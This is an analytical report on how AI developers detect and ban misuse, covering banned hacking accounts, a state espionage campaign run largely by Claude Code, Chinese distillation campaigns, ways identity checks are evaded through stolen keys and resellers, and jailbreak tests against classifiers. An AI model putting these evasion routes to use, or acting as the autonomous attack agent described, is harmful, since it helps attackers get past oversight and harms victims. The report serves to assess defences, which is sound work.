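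Anthropic said it banned the two toxin researchers because they had connected from unsupported regions. A scientist doing the same work from a permitted country, under their own name, would not have broken that rule. Anthropic concludes that a classifier can't tell good intent from bad in highly technical work, and that trusted access programmes are the only safe way to offer frontier biology. The cases support the first conclusion well but the second less directly, because nobody in them had got into such a programme and then misused it, or had tried to get in and failed.

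### The 832 banned accounts

Case studies can't show whether misuse is getting worse, because investigators choose them for being unusual. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) offers better evidence. It examined 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail on file to analyse, and the paper does not give the total number of bans.

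Each account's activity was summarised and matched to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the organisation MITRE. ATT&CK sorts hundreds of techniques, such as stealing stored passwords, under 14 tactics. The accounts yielded 13,873 matches, which covered all 14 tactics. Most users wanted help with preparation, and 560 of the 832 wrote malicious software. Only 54 used Claude for lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to another in a victim's network.

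Guru and colleagues scored each account's risk from 0 to 100. They gave up to 35 points for the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help and which interface the user had, and up to 30 for actual or potential effects. About 33% of the accounts scored as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year, and 56% did in the second half.

They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. The sample consists of well-documented accounts, so fuller records will bring more serious activity into it. The scoring could also have shifted, since Claude graded the users' skill and Anthropic's classifiers supplied some of the scores for effects. Stronger models would also raise the scores for how much help was available, even if the same people made the same requests. That last possibility is hardly a flaw, since the argument for a halt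 is about the growth in uplift.

The change in what users asked for is harder to attribute to scoring. Use of Claude to find valid accounts inside an already breached network rose 8.9% between the two halves, while its use for phishing fell 8.6%. The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average, not far below the roughly 20 employed by the most skilled, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). The study is decent evidence that banned users were doing more dangerous things by early 2026, but it can't establish how much more dangerous, or whether users whom Anthropic never caught changed in the same way.

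One actor, GTG-1002, got the maximum score of 100. It was a state-sponsored espionage campaign that Anthropic made public in November 2025. Its operators connected Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to ordinary security-testing tools and let it work largely alone. Claude mapped the victims' networks, broke in, collected credentials and moved on to further systems, choosing what to try next. The operators set the overall direction and managed the final removal of the data. The campaign compromised government bodies and critical infrastructure in several countries.

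GTG-1002 looked unremarkable by the usual measures. It used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts, but its operators had built software to chain the steps together. One account of this sort may do more damage than hundreds belonging to people tinkering with malware, so a total that counts every banned account equally misses most of what matters. The ban also didn't stop others from using the method. By September 2026, Anthropic had found it in every class of hacker it investigated, and software that reproduces much of it was free to download.

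### Why a total of bans says little

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for the first six months of 2026. In the same period, 398,000 users appealed and 42,000 appeals succeeded. Anthropic doesn't break down the ban total, which covers harmful use as well as breaches of the terms of service and of the rules on supported regions. By comparison, the hacking study examined 832 accounts from a full year of bans.

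Even a precise count of bans for hacking would be hard to interpret without knowing how many hackers used the service. Suppose a company bans 1,000 hackers in one half-year and 2,000 in the next. If 10,000 hackers used the service in each period, the share the company caught rose from 10% to 20%, and the number it missed fell from 9,000 to 8,000. But the company would report the same counts if it caught 10% both times and the number of hackers doubled to 20,000. In that case, the number it missed rose from 9,000 to 18,000.

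Ban totals may also count the same people more than once. Anthropic found one network that resold access through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, so closing it would add thousands of bans to the total while stopping a single operation. If its operators opened new accounts and those were banned too, the total would rise further even though the earlier bans had failed to keep them out.

Appeals give a rough idea of how often developers ban honest users. About one appeal in nine or ten succeeded, and successful appeals came to less than 0.4% of bans. That figure may understate the error rate, because many people who lose an account by mistake will open one with a competitor instead of appealing. Automated networks of fake accounts also have little reason to appeal, so if they make up most of the bans, the overall rate would be low even if a larger share of real customers were banned by mistake.

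A developer could do better by having people review a random sample of traffic, or by having its own testers misuse the service and counting how many it caught. The nearest thing Anthropic has published is a search through 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions. It found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for harm. These results include harmless cases as well as worrying ones, but only for a group that Anthropic had already decided to watch.

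### Old methods, done faster

In October 2025 OpenAI said of its cases that malicious users "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and were not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. If that were still true, a stronger model would make existing crimes easier without enabling new kinds, and the case for a halt would be weaker.

OpenAI's later reports on influence campaigns mostly fit this pattern. In February 2026 OpenAI noted that some AI-written posts in a Russian operation got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them mattered more than the text. The two Chinese campaigns in its June report reached almost nobody. OpenAI put them in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which researchers use to rate an influence operation's reach from one to six.

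A Russian operation in Latin America did much better. It was the first category five operation that OpenAI had disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), a blog post about OpenAI's October report. Yet the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports for a superior. Local researchers who did not know they were working for Russians produced much of the published material, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The ban mainly took away help with office work, so the most successful operation in OpenAI's series is poor evidence that ChatGPT provides uplift or that a ban prevents harm.

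The same reports also support OpenAI's other finding, that people use several models. A man linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. He later had ChatGPT edit his status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without it. He also described using Chinese models on local machines. The refusal seems to have hindered the operation very little. OpenAI now sometimes tries to stop banned users from coming back. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that the company blocked new registrations after it closed the accounts of a Cambodian scam operation in August 2026.

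Hacking has changed more. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) still described gains in productivity. By May, the group had identified, for the first time, an exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI to attack a previously unknown flaw. The flaw let an attacker who already had a password get past the second login check in a widely used administration tool. The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google may have prevented this by finding it first and warning the software's maker.

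Google inferred from the code's textbook formatting and invented severity score that the criminals had used AI, though it did not think they had used its own model, Gemini. A company that looked only at its own banned accounts would have missed the case. Google found it because it also investigates attacks from the victims' side, which makes its reports a useful check on those of developers that rely mainly on their own logs.

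In a later report, from September, Google described attackers moving from simple prompts to more autonomous use of AI in live operations, according to *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026). *Google* (Mancini, 2026), a news story for The Hill, reports that in November the company declared that "the era of autonomous attacks has arrived". In the same announcement, its chief analyst, John Hultquist, said the attacks exploited known, unfixed problems much faster and on a larger scale, rather than relying on groundbreaking methods.

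Hultquist's remark is close to OpenAI's of a year earlier, and Anthropic agrees that none of its cases depended on an entirely novel technique. The part about speed has held up well. The part about new abilities now depends on whose abilities one means, because a person can get uplift from a method that is new to them but familiar to the world. Break-ins, stolen passwords and ransom demands are old, but GTG-10007 found previously unknown flaws, and the French-speaking activist did alone what used to take a team. Judged by uplift to the user, OpenAI's 2025 reassurance is out of date for hacking but still looks about right for influence campaigns.

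### Where Fable and Mythos fit in

Anthropic says that only one misuse case in its September report, a distillation campaign, involved its strongest models, Fable and the Mythos class. The others all ran on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This is Anthropic's most favourable finding about its own controls, and the company attributes it, at least for hacking, to stronger safeguards on the newer models.

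The models had not been available for long. Fable 5 came out in June and, allowing for its withdrawal, was public for little more than two of the nine months the report covers. All three biology bans with a published date came in May, before its release. Investigations also take time, so misuse that began in August may well not have reached a report in September. The 832 accounts date from before March 2026, so they provide no evidence about either model.

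Anthropic has given only selected partners access to Mythos, so an absence of misuse among these vetted organisations is some evidence for trusted access but none for classifiers or bans. The restriction also did not keep everyone else out, since Just Security reported that an outside group had reached Mythos through a vendor. Unauthorised access does not show that the group did harm, but it means that the lack of cases depends partly on what Anthropic was able to notice.

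Two episodes suggest that the controls had some effect. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. The Chinese developer Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills and eventually gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, explicitly because those had weaker safeguards. The controls protected Fable, but demand moved to other models, much as it had moved from Claude to a rival's model in the chikungunya case.

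The same result over a year with Fable on open sale would be much more persuasive evidence that a developer can release a stronger model without adding much to what misusers can do. So far, nearly all recorded misuse has involved models that would have stayed on the market under a halt in the summer of 2026. GTG-10007 and the chikungunya platform, for example, would still have had access to Claude. A halt at the start of 2025 would have prevented that, because most of the models they used did not yet exist.

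## Whether identity checks keep banned users out

A ban keeps someone out only if the developer recognises them when they return or makes returning too difficult. Neither is likely if a new account requires only a new email address. The main developers therefore check some customers' identities, but how thoroughly they check depends on what the customer wants to use.

### The checks now in force

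Regional limits cover the most people. Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) acknowledged that companies from such places were still gaining access, for example through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. RTÉ reported that Anthropic then barred any business more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, wherever the business operates. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China either. Some people there still reach American chatbots through virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location.

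A user in a permitted country may never have to show an identity document. Anthropic can demand one when its systems detect signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail the check. An honest customer with a blurry photo gets several attempts and can then contact Anthropic for help. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* describes similar occasional requests to ordinary users, to which OpenAI allows no exceptions.

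OpenAI also verifies customers who want particular products or models. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a business may have to supply its legal name and address, a tax or registration number and official documents, which OpenAI may compare with public records. Some customers must also show photo ID, and each person can verify only one account or organisation. This helps enforce bans, because someone banned after verifying would need another person's document to verify again. But a customer who fails verification keeps the access they already had, so a banned user who returns under a new name can skip the check and still use whatever OpenAI offers without it.

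Trusted access programmes ask for more and offer more. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026, all of which now include Mythos models:

- Defense Access is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software. Individuals can apply as well as organisations. They verify their identity and describe their work, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
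- Red Team Access is for organisations that attack systems with the owner's permission, and covers up to 75 people in each. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A small firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work.
- Specialized Access is for tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews these applications with the US government.

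Rejected applicants keep access to the ordinary models and can reapply after seven days. Applicants must also attest to their own security measures, which for the upper tiers include background checks on staff.

OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Its Blue tier accepts individual adults and reduces refusals on some models. Reduced refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra require the Red tier, which only organisations can apply for. Individuals go through a government ID check and a KYC check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since October they have also needed a physical security key to keep their access. Anyone who fails the checks stays on the standard safeguards, and OpenAI says its support staff cannot override the result.

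The biology programmes are narrower. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to selected institutions that already have a contract with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety, security and intended use, and even members cannot get help with weaponisation. Anthropic developed its own scheme with the US government, and had enrolled only the first participants when its *Made with Fable 5.1* announced the Mythos 5.1 model at the end of August 2026. Researchers outside these programmes can still use the ordinary models, which refuse more of their questions.

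### China as a natural experiment

Regional limits are close to a natural experiment on whether identity checks keep banned users out. Anthropic accepts no customers in China and no companies under Chinese control, so any use of Claude by a Chinese laboratory evades the limits. These laboratories have a strong reason to do so, because they can train their own models on Claude's answers, a method called distillation.

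Anthropic attributes distillation campaigns in 2026 to seven Chinese laboratories and gives the total number of exchanges (one request and its answer) for five of them.

| Company | Period | Exchanges | Fraudulent accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak | About 860 |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | About 6 |
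| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not published | Unknown |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | About 13 |

The last column uses only the traffic that Anthropic ties to a known number of accounts. Alibaba's figure comes from its peak of nearly 3 million exchanges a day, Moonshot's from almost 300,000 requests that it relayed over ten days, and Zhipu's from 770,609 exchanges in one part of its operation. The same accounts may have carried other traffic, so the true loads could be higher.

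Alibaba's campaign was the largest that Anthropic has measured. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which held nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Collecting 151 million answers would have taken 50 days even at the peak rate, so the campaign ran for at least seven weeks despite the controls. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which suggests that the three companies were buying access from the same resellers.

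The Chinese government disputes accusations of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) notes that Beijing rejected the claims in a US intelligence advisory that named six Chinese firms. Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's attributions. But it matters little for judging the controls which company was responsible, because someone got 151 million answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts either way.

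### What 860 exchanges a day implies

An account that makes 860 exchanges a day averages one about every 100 seconds around the clock. Nobody can type at that rate day and night, but a programmer running several AI agents can easily reach it, since each step an agent takes is a separate request. Moonshot's average of six exchanges a day would seem low even for someone who uses Claude to answer email.

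Usage limits would therefore restrict the wrong people. If Anthropic had capped every account at 100 exchanges a day, Alibaba would have needed about 30,000 accounts at its peak instead of 3,500. Moonshot and Xiaomi could have continued as before, while many honest programmers would have reached the cap by mid-morning.

Anthropic instead looks for what accounts have in common, using metadata to find networks of resold accounts. It tries to trace each network to an organisation before acting, so that it can remove the whole network at once. The drawback is presumably that some accounts stay open while investigators trace the rest. Anthropic also runs classifiers that recognise attempts to extract training data. Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes copied answers less useful.

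The experiment provides less evidence about passport checks than about location rules. Anthropic does not publish how many suspicious accounts it asked for identification, or how many of those passed. Anthropic may also have kept out smaller firms that tried to get access and gave up, which would not appear in the table.

Suppose, as a rough illustration with an invented price, that a false identity good enough to pass a universal identity check costs $200. If the account lasts 30 days at 860 exchanges a day, the check adds less than one cent to the cost of each answer. If Anthropic bans the account after one day, the check adds 23 cents, and replacing 3,500 accounts daily costs $700,000 a day. An identity check would therefore do much more against distillation if Anthropic also detected the accounts quickly.

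A hacking group that needs one account at a time would pay only $200 a day, even with bans that quick. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal group in Anthropic's records, sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for the data it took from one victim. Identity checks burden an operation that needs thousands of accounts far more than one that needs a few, although the smaller operation may do more immediate harm.

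### False identities, resold access and stolen keys

An identity check can fail even when the document is genuine. GTG-50020 tricked people into completing real KYC checks and then took over the verified sessions. It also stockpiled verified accounts at exchanges and online marketplaces. Anthropic does not report that the group used either technique against an AI developer. Still, asking for a live selfie as well as a passport does not help much if the passport's real owner has been tricked into completing the check.

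When a customer resells access, an identity check can identify the account's owner without identifying the people using it. The orthopoxvirus grant application came through an account whose owner was reselling access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, who together exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anthropic would have learned nothing about the virologist from seeing the reseller's valid passport.

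Some people use Claude without knowing it. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. One of these customers, probably linked to the Chinese military, was analysing camera footage of one person's movements. Another handled data for an agency of Russia's defence ministry. Neither could have told Anthropic why it was using Claude, because both thought they were using a Chinese model.

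Laboratories can also get Claude's answers without an account. SenseTime bought saved conversations from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' applications. MiniMax set up a shell company, with no visible link to itself, that sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic believes MiniMax did this to collect the conversations. Old conversations are no use for breaking into a particular network, but a laboratory can train a model on them, and that model doesn't inherit Claude's safeguards.

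Buying access from a reseller is risky. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, advertised cheap access to Claude, but gave its customers a different model and stole their Anthropic login details, which it sold to other resellers. Hearing enough such stories may deter casual offenders from buying resold access, but a laboratory with its own security team has less to fear.

A banned user can avoid the identity check by using a stolen API key, because the key's owner has already passed it. An API key is a secret code that a customer's software sends with each request to show which account to charge. Companies leave these keys exposed in public code, phone apps and websites, and criminals constantly search for them. A thief can use the computing for free or resell the key, and the activity appears to come from the owner.

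The French-speaking activist whom Anthropic tracks as GTG-50029 spread his requests over several stolen keys so that they would blend in with the owners' normal traffic. If Anthropic had banned the accounts it could see, it would have banned the keys' owners. The activist's targets included a platform for managing political campaigns, from which he took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

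Affiliates of the ShinyHunters extortion gang found keys to AI services inside companies they were already stealing from and switched to using them for their own work. One affiliate used a stolen key for about three weeks, and in that time broke into a French retail chain and continued to attack an earlier victim, a nonprofit.

Members of Anthropic's cyber programme must replace their keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even the lowest tier will no longer accept long-lived keys. A seven-day limit would have cut those three weeks to one, unless the thief was still inside the owner's network and could take the next key. It would not have prevented the gang's fastest breaches, which took a few hours. OpenAI accepts requests to its specialised GPT-6 Cyber model only from approved network addresses, so a thief cannot use a stolen key from any other address. OpenAI also requires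 approved customers to cover claims from third parties if anyone uses their credentials in breach of the terms, which gives them a financial reason to protect those credentials.

### The hunt for an unreleased model

The GTG-50020 case is the most direct test of whether stolen credentials lead to a restricted model. The group used to break into hotel booking and financial technology companies before it turned to the AI industry. It exploited an AI vendor's automated testing system to steal the vendor's keys for several providers' models, and immediately began using those keys to run its attacks. It then repeated the approach at other AI companies to look for an unreleased Claude model, but Anthropic says the group never gained access to one.

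Anthropic does not explain why, but a likely reason is that a stolen key gives access only to what its owner was allowed to use, and ordinary customers did not have the unreleased model. The distillation campaigns fit the same pattern, since all of them targeted models on general sale. Anthropic saw no attempts on Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, which were open only to approved partners.

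This is encouraging for trusted access, though the evidence comes from one group's failure and from attempts that Anthropic did not see. Other criminals are now trying to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside testers and the trusted access programmes themselves. At least one group has reportedly succeeded, reaching Mythos through a vendor in the case that Just Security described.

### Making checks compulsory

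Developers mostly decide for themselves whom to check and how, so a banned user can look for the provider with the weakest check. The biology platform that returned after its ban did something similar when it sent its difficult questions to a more permissive model. A law requiring every provider to check identities would make this harder.

In June 2026 the US government came close to requiring one model's users to be vetted. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Trump administration pushed OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6 to entities the government approved. The administration lifted the restriction in July after further testing. OpenAI agreed to the arrangement but, according to DW, objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default". Approving a short list of users for a few weeks is much easier than checking every customer of every developer indefinitely.

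The best-known proposal for a general duty would apply instead to businesses that rent out computing power. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim argue that these businesses should verify customers who use enough computing power to train a frontier model, and report high-risk cases to the government. Few companies can supply that much, which makes the rule easier to enforce. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule that would require American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers and report any who train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

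These proposals would do little about the cases in developers' records. A fraudster with a chatbot subscription, or someone who rents a machine to run an open-weight model, uses a tiny fraction of the computing power that would trigger a report. A check on compute could catch a laboratory that trains on Claude's answers using rented American chips, but not one that uses its own chips in its own country.

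To reach people who misuse finished models, lawmakers would have to require identity checks from developers and from everyone who passes access along, including honest application makers. Trusted access programmes already do this by contract. OpenAI bans resale of Daybreak access. Anthropic approves each outside service separately and does not yet accept products that let a member's customers prompt the model directly. Extending such terms to every chatbot built on Claude or GPT would be a much larger task.

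### What banks have learned

For decades, anti-money-laundering rules have required banks to check their customers' identities, but the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of laundered money, and probably about 0.2%.

For *Global Shell Games* (2012), Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested identity checks by writing to more than 3,700 firms that set up companies for clients. They posed as customers who wanted to stay anonymous, some of whom showed obvious signs of corruption or terrorism. In 48% of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it did not ask for any. International standards already called for these checks, so the existence of a rule is weak evidence that firms follow it. A banned user, like a criminal looking for a shell company, also needs to find only one careless provider.

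However, the seizure figure is a poor guide to what AI checks could achieve, because it counts only the money that authorities recovered and leaves out criminals whom the checks deterred. Developers that keep logs also have better evidence than banks in one respect, because they can read the user's request, while a bank can see that money moved but often has to guess why.

Developers are worse off than banks in other ways. A developer cannot take back an exploit that a user has already copied, whereas a bank can freeze an account with the money still in it. Launderers usually need the legitimate financial system eventually, because they want to spend the money, but someone banned from Claude can download an open-weight model and never deal with a provider again. Strict checks on AI customers could therefore work better than banks' checks and still prevent less harm.

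An audit like the one by Findley and colleagues would be worth running on AI developers and resellers, because it would give a direct estimate of the chance of evasion. With the developers' consent, testers could apply under false identities and count how many applications were accepted.

### What honest users pay

Identity checks require people to hand over documents that they can't easily replace. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some Claude users worry about how their data will be stored and used. Anthropic says it does not train models on the data and that its contractor may use it only to verify identity and prevent fraud. Such restrictions do less to prevent theft. The group GTG-50020 stole people's documents along with their verified sessions, and every new collection of passports gives such groups another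 target.

Some honest users cannot pass at all. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every region. It also removed some individual members after a technical error in its verification process, and told them to reapply without promising to restore their access. One of them wrote in a forum post, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, that they had held approval for more than a month, lost it, and then failed the new check. They said support staff could not restore the earlier result. This is one person's account, but it fits OpenAI's stated policy that nobody can override a verification decision.

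The exclusion is much wider in biology. Fable models refuse professional work in biology and drug development, so biologists and chemists are limited to the weaker Opus models for now, according to Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*. When Mythos 5.1 came out, only a set of US organisations could use it. A virologist in Nairobi gets no benefit from a model that only approved American laboratories can use. Trusted access therefore does some of the same harm as a halt, but only to the people it leaves out.

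Confidentiality for businesses creates a different problem, because under a zero-data-retention contract the developer does not store the customer's prompts or the model's answers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* temporarily lets eligible customers use Fable for their own internal applications without the usual 30-day storage, and some products built on Claude may offer the same to their business customers.

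Real-time classifiers still screen zero-retention traffic, but investigators cannot read it afterward. An identity check partly makes up for that if the verified customer is also the user. If the customer is an intermediary, as in the chikungunya case, Anthropic may know neither who asked nor what they asked. Zero retention is safest when the developer has verified the business and the business does not pass access on to others.

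### Casual offenders, organised crime and states

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* states that the company's vetting measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse". How much misuse the measures prevent depends mainly on how skilled the offender is and how badly they want the model.

Someone who runs small scams under their own name has no stock of false documents and may not know how to find a stolen API key. If a developer bans them and then asks for a passport, they may well give up or settle for a worse model. Identity checks are most likely to work on these users, though no developer has published figures on how many respond this way. Stopping them would matter a great deal, because controls did much better in the earlier calculation when blocked users gave up.

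Even a lone offender can evade these checks. The French-speaking activist had no organisation behind him, but he got around them by writing a program to find exposed keys. As AI makes such programs easier to write, identity checks will probably be able to stop fewer people.

Organised criminals and well-funded laboratories can usually pay to get around identity checks on generally available models. Alibaba quickly moved to a second pool of accounts, which suggests that such groups are almost certain to evade the checks. States can also issue genuine identity documents to anyone they like, so even a perfect test for forgeries would not stop an intelligence service.

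Restricting a model to a small vetted group has worked better against these offenders, but the protection weakens as the group grows. If each member has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of having their access stolen, a group of 500 has about a 39% chance of at least one theft in a year. With 15,000 members, which is only 200 organisations at the 75-person limit of Red Team Access, a theft is practically certain, and the thief gets a model with some of its safeguards loosened.

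## How well classifiers hold in tests

A classifier screens the content of a request, so it works the same way whether the request comes from a stolen key or a legitimate account. In the earlier calculation, the value of access controls depended on the chance of evading them. Developers and outside testers have come closest to measuring that chance by staging attacks on classifiers.

### From written rules to a blocked answer

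*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds these safeguards. Staff write a policy, called a constitution, that lists the kinds of content to block and to allow. The one for chemical weapons blocks content about purifying restricted chemicals but allows high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training then writes example requests and answers for every category. The developers translate and reword the examples, add disguised versions of the harmful ones, mix in harmless text from contractors, and train another language model to tell harmful from harmless text.

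One classifier scores the request before the model answers. A second rescores the answer after every token (a word or piece of a word), and the system cuts the answer off if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more honest ones. Sharma and colleagues tried many settings and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on wrongful refusals. One limit allowed refusals in ordinary conversations of several turns to rise by at most half a percentage point.

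Running a second language model over every conversation is expensive. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reduced the cost by screening in two stages. The first stage is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the guarded model already computes as it writes. They estimate that a probe on one mid-sized model needs about 377,000 operations per token, against 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In a month of real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges to a full classifier, which scored the request and the answer together. The system then combined the two results:

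**final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score**

A false alarm at the first stage costs only some computing, so the developers can set the probe to be very sensitive.

When the final score is too high, the user gets a refusal or, with Fable 5, an answer from a weaker model. All of this happens automatically within seconds. Human investigators get involved only later, when they review the logs.

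### What paid attackers found

Anthropic tested a prototype by offering up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. A single forbidden answer is less worrying, because a novice trying to make a weapon would need help with many steps and could not tell a wrong answer from a right one. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 183 active participants spent a total of about 4,720 hours looking for a universal jailbreak.

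The participants tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports showed answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. The best participant got six answers in full detail across all their reports. At that rate, an attacker would have about a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. A process with ten independent steps would then succeed only 0.6% of the time, though a patient attacker could retry failed steps.

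The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product. A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, was far more practical. It cut the success rate of a stored set of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%, while raising the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Because the stored jailbreaks were not adapted to the new defence, a determined person would probably succeed more often.

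Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs through similar bounty programmes, with eight questions instead of ten. They counted a flaw as high-risk if it got more than five questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Attack queries | High-risk flaws | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) |
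|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 4, after 27 hours on average | 0.073% | 100 |
| Request and answer scored together | 226,000 | 2 | 1, after 100 hours | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | None | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then classifier | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The large cost reduction is credible. The last design needs less than a twenty-fifth of the computing the previous generation used, so cost is no longer much of an excuse for leaving a model unguarded.

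The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts of flaws are small. At the previous generation's rate, testers would have found between three and four high-risk flaws on average in 198,000 queries, and they would have found one or none by chance about 12% of the time. The size of the fall in refusals also depends on which earlier system is used as the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the previous-generation system they tested themselves had a rate of only 0.073%.

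### Attacks that run by themselves

According to a footnote in the same paper, experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage classifier design, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools to do so.

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) measured its effect on the three Claude models that had Anthropic's classifiers at the time. Between 92% and 100% of the jailbroken versions of 25 harmful biology requests got past the latest classifier. Anthropic guards one of the three models, Sonnet 4.5, with the last design in the table, which survived 1,736 hours in the bounty programme.

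The jailbroken models also lost less than 5% of their ability. Earlier jailbreaks often made models much worse at their work, but developers can no longer count on that loss for protection. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two older jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a test of graduate-level science fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other.

The bounty and the automated attack had very different results because they involved different attackers. An ordinary person who spends a weekend trying seems very unlikely to evade a good biology classifier, but in early 2026 a specialist team with the right software was almost certain to succeed. Few criminals have such a team now, but software is easy to copy. Automated attacks tend to query the model repeatedly, a pattern that account monitoring can look for.

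The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that, for certain kinds of malicious request, the institute's experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak a model as to jailbreak one released six months earlier, with the time rising from minutes to several hours. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the leader of the institute's red team (staff who simulate attacks), attributes the increase to companies' investment in particular defences, not to more capable models. On one model, a jailbreak took about five hours for a narrow class of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests.

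Hacking safeguards were catching up by the spring of 2026. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the lab's red team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

The institute has still broken every system it has tested, though it has advantages a criminal lacks. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, and the private reasoning of the monitoring models. It also switched off some protections so the testers could probe the others separately. The joint biology tests with OpenAI and Anthropic found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. An outsider would probably have needed longer to find them.

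### Models released since June 2026

VKTR reports that an outside bounty programme of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak before Fable 5 launched in June. Within days of the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model. Anthropic denied that this was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

Such disputes are hard to settle because a jailbreak can unlock anything from a trivial answer to a working attack. Anthropic has therefore drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of hacking jailbreaks. A jailbreak scores higher if it takes attackers further beyond what their existing tools can do, works on more tasks, needs less effort to use and is easier to discover. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw that month would have been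 serious, but one that did so now would score zero because every scanner already detects it.

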